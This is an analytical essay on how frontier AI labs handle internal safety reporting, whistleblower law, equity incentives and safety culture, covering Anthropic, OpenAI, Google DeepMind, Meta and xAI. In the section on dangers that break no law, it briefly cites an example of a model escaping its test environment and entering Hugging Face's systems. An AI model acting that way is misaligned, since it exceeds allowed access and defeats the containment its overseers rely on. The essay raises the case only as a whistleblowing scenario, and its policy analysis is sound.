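A lab can test whether its rule on contact with outsiders is clear before anyone's job depends on it. It could give 20 researchers and the security team the same ten situations, such as an evaluator asking on Signal whether a rumour about a model is true, and compare their answers about what the rule allows. Where the answers differ, the lab should rewrite the rule, and it shouldn't punish anyone over that point until it has.

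## Raising a safety concern inside the lab

Staff who see a danger usually tell their employer before telling anyone outside. In 75% of successful whistleblower cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, the person had reported internally first, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, expects the share in AI to be at least as high.

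### A skipped evaluation at Anthropic

Suppose an Anthropic engineer finds, two weeks before a launch, that the logs of a model's alignment assessment stop at an earlier version. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that it will do such assessments systematically, but the policy has no fixed list of tests. She can't be sure that anyone has broken a rule, or even that the newer version went untested, since the team may have stored the results elsewhere.

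The easiest step for an employee with a safety concern is to ask about it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave staff a new version of its policy on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it published that version on 24 March. According to Anthropic's update log, the new version added more reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations.

An informal inquiry doesn't start an investigation, which makes it easier for a researcher to ask a question that may turn out to be silly. Whoever knows where the results are can answer it in five minutes. But the RSP requires Anthropic to investigate promptly, document the findings and update the board only in response to reports. If a colleague tells the researcher that an earlier test was close enough, there may be no record that she asked. She should put the question in writing and decide beforehand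 how long she will wait for a good answer.

She can file a formal report under her name or anonymously. Under the version of the policy that AIWI reviewed in December 2025, anonymous reports went through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool, to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who was then Jared Kaplan. The tool can hide her name, but the contents of the report may still identify her. If only six people can read those logs and she asked about them last week, the RSO can easily guess who wrote it. Someone who wants to stay anonymous is probably better off not asking informally first.

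In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic now promises staff a choice of people to take safety concerns to, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. An employee worried about a launch has good reason to choose the executive, because the RSO may have approved the launch.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if an employee's report concerns the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic added this rule in version 3.0, in February 2026, and kept it unchanged in versions 3.1 to 3.4. Under the December 2025 policy, such reports went to the company's president. The new rule is better, but it doesn't require the board member to be independent of management or to run the investigation. A stronger rule would give the investigation to a board member who isn't an executive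 and let that person hire outside help.

Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly of any other report that an investigation substantiates and that involves a material safety risk. The board learns of the rest, including unsubstantiated reports, in a quarterly update. If a report is filed the day after one update, the board could hear of it about three months later, long after the launch. In the RSP, Anthropic doesn't promise these updates to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although the trust gets regular briefings on the Risk Reports.

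The RSP also sets no deadline for the investigation. A lab could fix this with a rule that if anyone reports a missing pre-launch test, the launch is held until someone outside the launch team has seen the results. An angry employee could abuse the rule by falsely reporting a missing test, but checking whether the results exist should take only a few hours.

### What counts as retaliation

Anthropic doesn't define retaliation in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its December 2025 policy described internal reports of RSP violations as legally protected, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) said it would ask which law that claim was based on.

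The *Raising Concerns Policy* that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January defines retaliation more fully. The definition includes dismissal, demotion, harassment, reduced responsibilities, and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. It does not include "honest feedback or performance management".

That exclusion is necessary, because a lab must be able to criticise poor work by someone who once filed a report. It will also cause most disputes, because a manager who wants to punish someone can write a bad review. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which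 she denies. As the paper points out, almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and the remaining staff notice it anyway.

For certain kinds of complaint, such as harassment, OpenAI may check on people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, but a promotion or bonus decision may come much later. A lab could have someone outside the reporter's management line examine any dismissal, demotion or poor rating in the year after a safety report, and compare it with her earlier performance reviews.

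### The same report at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the engineer's report could follow either of two routes:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, including noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework |
| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or the security teams | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
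| First reply | Within two business days, as a target | No deadline |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |
| Further news | An update within 30 days, unless circumstances prevent it | Notice when the review ends |
| Who else may hear | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

An engineer who finds a skipped test usually can't know before an investigation whether someone dropped it on purpose, which would be misconduct, or just forgot it, which would only be a safety concern. She would do better to report possible misconduct, because the policy protects anyone with a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred".

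OpenAI has a fair reason for the lighter route. Researchers disagree about safety all the time, and formally investigating each disagreement would be slow and would treat colleagues as suspects. The weakness is that the review only checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, Compliance can close the matter even if the decision is bad.

A warning can therefore pass through this process and change nothing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that report is right, the warnings reached people with the authority to act on them. The policy would have worked better if it had required executives to answer such warnings in writing and send their answers to the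 board's committee.

The policy is still unusually detailed. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, although AIWI advised OpenAI on the revision and so has some stake in it. Staff may go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first. If they use the anonymous Integrity Line, OpenAI says it can't see the metadata that would identify them, and it can send them questions through the system.

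Under the policy, contract staff should report to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency, so a contractor's warning about a model may have to pass through a company that wants to keep OpenAI's business. The policy also lists the use of "non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct but doesn't name the approved ones. This rule is relevant to the dismissals of October 2026, in which OpenAI objected to a researcher's use of Signal.

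### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about the other labs. AIWI found in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published their whistleblowing policies only in fragments or not at all. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey published in July 2025, xAI said it had a non-public policy covering only its own employees.

If a lab keeps its policy private, job applicants can't compare it with other labs' policies and outside lawyers can't point out its gaps, though the policy may still be good and staff can presumably read it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The same index graded governance and accountability, which includes whistleblowing, at B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI,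 C− for Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and F for xAI. Those grades also reflect each company's structure, so they are only a rough guide to the quality of its reporting channel.

### The Right to Warn letter

OpenAI and Anthropic published their policies after staff campaigned for better ones. The best-known demands were in the June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". TechRepublic reported that all the signatories then working at OpenAI signed anonymously.

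Its four demands have had mixed success:

| Demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risk | Mostly met at OpenAI and Anthropic; Google says it won't enforce its clause against people who leave |
| An anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and independent experts | Partly met: OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous internal channels, but these don't lead directly to all three |
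| A culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Disputed, especially since OpenAI's dismissals in October |
| No punishment for making confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed | Not met |

The letter's last demand would require a company to let employees publish its secrets if they decided that the internal process had failed. TechRepublic summarised this as an end to whistleblower retaliation, which is less specific and easier to grant. OpenAI (2026) cited national security when it announced a revised policy that still bans revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure.

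Companies reasonably worry that an employee could be wrong about the danger and still give a rival a valuable design. A compromise would be to let staff take confidential evidence to an approved outside body if the lab hasn't answered a report within, say, 60 days. The body could check the claim without publishing the secret.

Juliette Powell, a New York University professor who has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic in 2024 that such letters achieve little without public support. The record so far mostly supports her. OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement terms after press coverage, and AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first major AI company to publish a reporting policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. Laws were coming, though, and Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both mandate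 whistleblower protections.

### What the law protects

A lab can rewrite its own policy, so an employee who expects trouble needs to know what the law guarantees. That depends heavily on where she works:

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
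| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, former employees, applicants, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law in the fields it covers, including the AI Act | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited cases |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Matters of public interest such as crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to anyone's health or safety, and cover-ups | The employer or a listed regulator; the press under stricter conditions |
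| US federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The employer, Congress or federal authorities |

Under SB 53, the Anthropic engineer may not be a covered employee if her job is to speed up training code and she found the missing logs by accident. She would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a breach of law.

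It also matters which document required the test. A developer that violates the framework it publishes under SB 53 breaks the law, so the employee could report the violation without showing that anyone might die. But if only the voluntary RSP required the test, skipping it might break a promise but not the law. Labs could make this clear to staff by marking which commitments are also legal duties.

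SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, update them every month on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. OpenAI's policy promises fewer updates than the law requires, because someone who raises a safety concern is only told when the review has ended.

The EU directive gives an employer seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. According to the EU appendix of OpenAI's policy, people who go to the press are protected only in limited cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or when a report brought no appropriate action in time.

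### Dangers that break no law

The 2024 letter said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not illegal. SB 53 only partly fills this gap. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million. A billion conversations would produce 1,000 cases, but each would be a separate incident with one victim, so they would not meet this definition.

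British law would probably protect that researcher better, since a danger to any one person's health can be enough. She would still need to reasonably believe that reporting it was in the public interest, which shouldn't be hard to show.

Sayidali and colleagues give a different example, in which a model broke out of its test environment and then entered Hugging Face's systems. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might break out and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether American law would have protected that person. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts, though New York is an exception.

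The federal bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. Companies might fear that the standard would let any pessimistic employee reveal secrets, but the bill protects disclosures to officials and superiors, which are less likely than disclosures to the press to make a model's design public.

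Under the bill, workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). The bill would also stop companies from using contract clauses to force such disputes into private arbitration, where other staff would not hear of them.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

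A rival proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, could weaken existing protections. It has its own whistleblower provisions, but *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. Unless Congress exempts SB 53's employment rules, staff in California could lose those protections.

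### How channels fail

A reporting channel can look complete on paper and still be useless. An assessor can look for these signs:

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Staff don't know the channel exists | Asked without warning, few can say where they would report a skipped test |
| Staff don't trust it | Almost all reports are anonymous, or whole departments never file any |
| The investigator made the decision in question | The same name is on the launch approval and the findings |
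| Nothing comes back to the reporter | Reports have no dated reply, or people file the same concern again |
| The warning arrives but the launch date wins | The lab substantiates reports but never changes a launch because of them |
| Managers punish people quietly | Reporters' ratings fall, or they leave, more often than colleagues in similar jobs |

A year with no reports is hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing went wrong, that staff settle problems by talking to each other, or that they are afraid to report them. A short anonymous survey could help distinguish these explanations by asking staff whether they had seen something worth reporting and what they did about it.

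AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. This is plausible, particularly where the policies are new, but judging how common the problem is at any one lab would require a sample size and response rates. No frontier lab appears to have published a survey of its staff on this question.

Firmer figures come from finance, where AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. If 75% of all whistleblowers reported internally first, as in the successful cases of 2021, then those who did so suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who did not (0.95 ÷ 0.75, divided by 0.05 ÷ 0.25). This is only a rough estimate because the two percentages describe different groups. An employer also can't punish someone for a report it never hears about.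 Even so, anyone planning to report something serious would be wise to speak to a lawyer first.

AIWI wants labs to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and whether reporters are satisfied with the process. Anthropic has committed to monitoring its reporting system and having it reviewed internally and externally, and AIWI says the company shared some usage data informally during a review with METR. The most useful addition to AIWI's list would be the number of reports that led the lab to delay a launch, repeat a test or change a safeguard.

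## Rewarding staff through pay, equity and promotion

An engineer deciding whether to report a skipped test may be thinking about her next promotion and the shares she hasn't earned yet. Even without threatening her, a lab can discourage her from reporting it by rewarding other work more.

### Paying for one task out of two

Economists usually analyse this problem with a model from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee divides her attention among several tasks, and her employer can measure some of them better than others. She gets a fixed salary plus a reward for whatever the employer measures. Because the tasks all draw on the same attention, a larger reward for one leads her to put less effort into the others.

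Their main example is teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. These teachers may neglect their pupils' curiosity and writing, which the tests don't measure. One teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

Suppose a researcher has 40 hours a week for two tasks. Each hour on the first adds one point to a benchmark score that everyone sees. The second is looking for faults in the lab's safety tests, and nobody scores this work. She likes both tasks but tires of each, so the first hour on either is worth $40 to her and each further hour on the same task is worth $1 less. With no bonus, she splits the week evenly.

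The lab then offers her $20 a point. She moves hours to the benchmark until the last hour on each task is worth the same to her, which happens at 30 hours on the benchmark ($11 of interest plus the $20 bonus) and 10 on the safety check ($31 of interest). Suppose each benchmark point is worth $100 to the lab, and each of the first 20 hours of checking is worth $300.

| Bonus per point | Hours on benchmark | Hours on safety check | Value of benchmark gain | Total value to the lab, before pay |
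|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| $20 | 30 | 10 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| $40 | 40 | 0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The largest bonus doubles the benchmark gain but halves the total value. A manager who looks only at the benchmark will conclude that the bonus works.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one task. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. A lab that can't tell good safety work from bad should therefore be careful about how much it pays for benchmark gains.

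The example leaves out the possibility that a bonus makes her work longer hours, and it assumes she is willing to do the check without one. That is plausible for research she enjoys, but less so for reading thousands of test transcripts, which she may only skim if she is paid just a salary.

In the model, an employer has two remedies besides weaker bonuses. It can put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another, or restrict the competing task. For example, a lab could refuse to record a benchmark gain until someone has finished the safety check.

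### What staff earn, and when

Equity is usually the largest reward at a frontier lab. The best figures come from Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had about 5,300 employees and had issued 1.77 billion stock options, which let staff buy shares at a fixed price averaging $2.91. It had also issued more than a billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares once an employee has earned them. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) puts the average holding at nearly $44 million, based on the offer price of $83 a share.

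Individual holdings vary widely around that average, which divides the total by current staff although some former staff also hold shares. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million and about 600 held more than $100 million, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a CNN report. The research firm Sacra estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees held $1 million or more. It counted only vested equity, which employees had worked long enough to keep, and this may explain much of the gap. Reuters could not verify either estimate, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026).

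Vesting gives people a reason to stay, and technology companies commonly spread an equity grant over four years. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of its staff in September 2026 had joined in the previous 21 months. On a four-year schedule, those newer employees would have earned at most 44% of their first grant.

The vesting schedule can also affect how much risk new staff take. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped a rule under which new staff earned no equity in their first six months. One aim was to let them take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. The change should also make it a little easier for them to question a senior colleague's results.

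Before a company lists its shares, staff can usually sell theirs only when the company arranges a sale. In 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. When Anthropic listed on the stock market, employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day, and they can sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. The founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, as Gulf News reports in *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

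Labs also have to respond to outside offers. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A lab that matches such offers lets its rivals decide whose work it rewards. Rivals will pay most for skills they can see and use, such as knowing how to train a stronger model, and someone whose best work that year was finding a fault in a secret safety test has much less to show them.

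### Non-competes at Google DeepMind

A non-compete clause stops people from working for a rival for some time after they leave. In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing four former employees, that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had non-competes of up to 12 months. Six months was common among developers, including some who worked on Google's Gemini models, while some senior researchers had a year. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

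The argument for a one-year noncompete clause is that a researcher can't forget a training method when she changes jobs. If leading labs are only a few months apart, most of what she knows will be out of date after a year away. But her skills will also be out of date, so the clause hurts her even if the company pays her for the whole year.

Non-competes probably weaken candour too. Someone who can start at another lab next month has less to fear from an angry manager. Almost all non-competes are unenforceable in California, so an employee who raises an objection in San Francisco could face much less risk than a colleague who raises the same objection in London. A lab could reduce the damage by waiving the clause for anyone who leaves within a year of making a safety report.

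### Promotion and credit

A promotion rewards past work as a bonus does, but it comes later and depends on what a committee remembers. In French-Owen's account of OpenAI, people historically advanced by having good ideas and carrying them out. That sounds healthy, though a committee can more easily picture an idea that became a product than a fault that never reached customers.

A paper brings its authors prestige inside the lab and job offers from outside. This reward has a similar bias, because a careful check that finds nothing wrong rarely becomes a paper. When the lab embargoes a paper or refuses to publish it, researchers lose part of the reward, and pay and promotion matter more.

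An easy improvement would be to name the people who ran each safety test in the document that reports it, and to say what each of them did. Managers could game this by adding their names to work they barely saw, as often happens with scientific authorship. Some testers may also prefer not to be named on a dangerous subject, so the lab should let them decline.

### What equity does to candour

The clearest cost of leaving is unvested equity. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The remaining $46 billion is roughly $8.7 million per employee, excluding restricted stock units. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that staff turnover at Anthropic had been very low because people knew what they would give up by leaving. He has no inside view of their motives, and many may stay because they like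 the work, but the sums are large enough to make his explanation believable.

Staff who stay also have a stake in the share price. An employee with the average $44 million in shares would lose $440,000 if delaying a launch lowered the price by 1%, and $22 million if an accident halved it. Considering only her own money, she should favour the delay if it cuts the chance of such an accident by more than two percentage points (0.44 ÷ 22).

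Equity therefore gives an employee some reason to be cautious, but mainly about harm that investors would notice. It gives her little reason to worry about a danger that falls on other people, or that nobody could trace to the company. It is also hard to predict how a delay would affect the share price, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay.

Pledging shares to charity doesn't remove an employee's stake in the share price. Anthropic matches shares that employees pledge. Those who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. An early employee with $10 million in vested shares could pledge $5 million and, with the company's $15 million match, direct $20 million to charity. Someone who cares little for luxury may still want the price to stay high, because a fall would cost her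 chosen charities twice what it would have cost her before she pledged.

The counterargument is that wealth makes people freer. Someone who has sold $2 million of shares can resign without worrying about rent, and may care less about the next $2 million than about the first. This seems right about resignation. Kokotajlo was willing to give up equity at OpenAI to keep his freedom to criticise it, though most people would find that easier with money already in the bank.

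It is less clear that rich employees argue more while they stay. They may leave quietly because they can afford to, and the lab then never hears their criticism. Those with the most financial freedom will also tend to be early employees, while most of Anthropic's staff are recent hires with more left to earn. An assessor could test whether wealth frees people to speak in 2027, when employees will be able to sell the next 35% of their holdings. If it does, signed objections should then increase more among staff who could sell a lot than among those who could not.

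After those first two opportunities to sell, most staff must use a 10b5-1 plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The law requires at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Companies more often impose such plans only on senior executives.

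The arrangement benefits safety. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic staff, said it could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information openly, because employees can't quickly trade on what they hear. A lab without such a rule might keep a serious test result from its own researchers for fear of insider trading. But employees know when their own sales are due, so one who finds a problem shortly before her sale has a reason to wait until after it to write the problem up.

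### Votes for Anthropic's employees

Anthropic also gives Class E shares to employees other than the founders, according to the October 2026 prospectus in its Form S-1. These shares carry votes but no right to profits. Mowshowitz says the company allots them almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity.

The votes cover much less than the existence of a special class might suggest:

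| Matter | Who votes |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through its single Class T share |
| Electing the other directors, and most other stockholder matters | The founders' single Class F share, with 50.1%; Class A shares, with 49.9% |
| A narrow set of special matters | Class E has votes |

The two percentages in the middle row add up to 100, which leaves nothing for Class E in ordinary votes. Employees can vote any Class A shares they own, but the founders outvote them. If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote follows the split among Class A votes, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), so Class E doesn't break the tie.

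Public descriptions of the special matters are vague. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* calls them only "a narrow set of issues". A month before the filing became public, The Information reported that employee shares would break ties on some corporate questions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which suggests that at least one of the matters concerns the trust's powers. That makes Class E more useful as a check on the trustees than on the founders. Stockholders don't vote on individual launches, so a researcher can't use these shares to stop one.

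Tying votes to pledges lets people vote in proportion to money they have promised to give away, which is good, but it also concentrates votes among earlier hires. Someone hired in 2023 with a million vested shares could pledge half of them, or 500,000. Someone hired in 2025 with 100,000 could pledge only a quarter, or 25,000, and would have about a twentieth as many votes as the first person with a tenth as many shares.

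Employees can also lose their special votes. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row in the company that holds their share, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then redeems both Class F and Class E for nothing. The founders' control would end at the same time, and the trust would become more powerful.

A lab that wanted employee votes to protect its safety policy could give each employee one vote and require a majority to approve before the board weakens a written commitment. Management could still influence the result through hiring, and staff with valuable shares might vote to weaken the policy.

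### Separate jobs for safety work

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports a separate career track for safety researchers. Staff whose results are easy to measure can earn bonuses for them, while safety researchers get a good fixed salary that gives them no reason to neglect unmeasured work. The evidence comes from ordinary businesses. Electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff, rather than use outside agents, when part of a seller's performance is hard to measure. Franchise owners face strong incentives, while managers of identical company-owned stores get no incentive pay.

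Giving safety work to a separate team has a drawback that the simple version of the model leaves out. The engineers who build the AI systems may stop looking for problems, although they are the first to see many of them. Balmaceda's *Job Design and Incentives* (2011), a theoretical paper, finds that firms have less reason to narrow jobs when moral standards motivate the staff. A lab that hires people who care about safety can therefore leave more safety work in everyone's job, as long as it has judged their motives correctly.

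A lab can create a safety track in name only by renaming ordinary posts or moving its weaker researchers there. Staff will notice if nobody on the track reaches the top pay grade. An assessor should compare pay and promotion rates on the safety and product tracks for people with similar experience, and ask how many people have moved in each direction.

### Safety goals in performance reviews

Adding safety goals to everyone's performance review keeps safety work part of their main job and makes managers discuss it. This works best where a good measure already exists, as with Anthropic's goal of finding jailbreaks as effectively as its bug bounty does. Elsewhere, it may only replace one narrow target with another. For example, researchers can split one fault into five reports if the lab counts reported faults, or choose quick checks if it counts completed ones.

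Grading a random sample of the work in depth is harder to game, but it makes pay riskier. Suppose a lab pays a guaranteed bonus of $20 an hour for benchmark work and examines one safety check in ten. To offer the same expected bonus for safety checks, it would have to pay $200 an hour for the good ones it examines. A researcher who did a proper 20-hour check would then have a one-in-ten chance of $4,000 instead of a guaranteed $400, a gamble many people would dislike. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the cost of making staff bear risk grows with the square of the reward, so large rewards for rare, noisy measurements quickly become expensive.

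For most safety duties, a minimum standard is probably better than a reward. Researchers must do the required checks properly to be promoted, but they aren't paid extra for doing more. They then have no reason to inflate the number of checks, although some will do only the minimum.

### Credit for stopping a project

Labs find it hardest to reward staff for saying that the lab's work, or their own, should stop. Astro Teller, who runs X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative technology, said in a 2016 talk that X gave bonuses to every member of teams that ended their own projects, and promoted people for doing so. This shows that a company can reward such decisions, but Teller didn't compare these teams with teams that got no bonus. X's projects also usually stopped because they wouldn't work, and stopping a model that works well and would sell costs a company much more.

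Staff can abuse a system that gives them credit for stopping projects. A team could start a weak project in order to end it, or take credit for stopping one that had already failed. A researcher could also exaggerate a danger to get a rival's project cancelled and free up its chips. The lab should therefore reward staff for the quality of their evidence, whichever way the decision goes, even if a well-founded worry turns out to be wrong.

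A panel from other teams could review an employee's objection to a launch about a year later, using the information available when the employee wrote it, and decide whether it deserved a bonus. The panel should not include anyone whose launch the objection delayed. The people who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 would be a good test for OpenAI, because the company agreed with them and held the model back. By late 2027, OpenAI will be able to check its records to see whether they have done better or worse than colleagues who had similar performance ratings before the delay.

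## Selecting staff and sustaining professional norms

A bonus for well-founded objections achieves little if nobody objects, and whether staff do depends largely on whom the lab hires and what newcomers learn from colleagues. Ouchi thought shared values were the control that suited research. A lab can build them deliberately, though this takes longer than writing a rule.

### How a lab builds norms

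A lab can judge candidates' belief in its mission better by asking when they last stopped or delayed their own work because of a doubt, and what they lost by doing so, than by asking whether they share the mission. The direct question mostly tests whether they have read the chief executive's essays. A former colleague can also confirm a candidate's account of stopping or delaying work.

Labs also attract people who already agree about the technology. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former staff of frontier labs. The academics were more skeptical than the lab researchers that automated AI research would lead to explosive progress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction makes sense because someone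 who expects AI to stall has less reason to join a frontier lab.

Induction can teach newcomers things that a written policy can't, such as how the lab responds to objections in practice. A lab could show them real decisions that staff challenged, with the original messages, and have the challengers explain what happened next. At least one objection should be one that turned out to be wrong, so that newcomers see how the lab treated the person who raised it.

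If the research lead gives an opinion first in an internal debate, junior staff who disagree have to contradict it or keep quiet. Asking everyone to write down their view beforehand avoids this. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, describes safety culture as permitting a junior operator to override a senior one. It also warns against treating culture as a mechanism that does the safety work itself.

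Staff also notice what their leaders praise. In October 2026, Amodei replied in public to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei listed costly choices he was proud of, including strict biological safeguards and the delay of Mythos, and accepted that the company could have handled three of Calvin's nine complaints better. Staff can learn from the reply that Amodei is proud of delaying a model, but not how he would react if one of them demanded the delay.

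What embarrasses people is harder to observe, but the journalist Rowland Manthorpe recorded an example in *Notes on Anthropic*. After an interview, a researcher mentions that a former professor expects AI to greatly improve the quality of advice. When Manthorpe tells him he should have said so on the record, the researcher replies, "That's not the Anthropic way."

### Accounts from inside and outside

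Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning publicly in early September 2026, compared the two companies' staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He had spent less than a year at Anthropic and may have seen little beyond his own part of each company.

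The difference he noticed may come partly from researchers moving between labs. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a pattern of OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers going to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded after disagreeing with OpenAI's approach to safety. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Each move strengthens the norms at Anthropic but removes a likely objector from OpenAI, so the industry as a whole may be no safer.

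The programmer Steve Yegge compares an experienced professional's chance of being hired at Anthropic to a student player's chance of reaching the National Football League in *The Anthropic Hive Mind* (2026), an essay he calls "just hunches". Hiring very able people does not ensure that they will raise objections.

Evidence about Google DeepMind and xAI comes mostly from disputes and company documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies. Google DeepMind scored 10% and Anthropic 50% for their leaders' stated commitment to managing risk. xAI scored 50% on risk culture, while eight companies scored 10% or less. It received credit for saying that it might survey employees about important future developments. A company could raise such scores by adding a sentence to its framework, so they are weak evidence of how staff behave.

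| Lab | Account | Date | How the author knew | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yegge | February 2026 | Had met some of its staff | Extremely selective hiring |
| Anthropic | Manthorpe | About May 2026 | Attended events and interviewed staff | Strong shared beliefs and a reluctance to sound optimistic |
| Anthropic | Coxon | September 2026 | Had worked there that year | Staff who know the risks but feel they must race |
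| OpenAI | French-Owen | 2025 | Had worked there for about a year | Projects that start without permission; promotion for good ideas |
| OpenAI | Coxon | September 2026 | Had worked there before Anthropic | Staff who underrate what is at stake |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who objected to their contracts | October 2026 | Worked there | Open discussion among colleagues of a ban on criticism |
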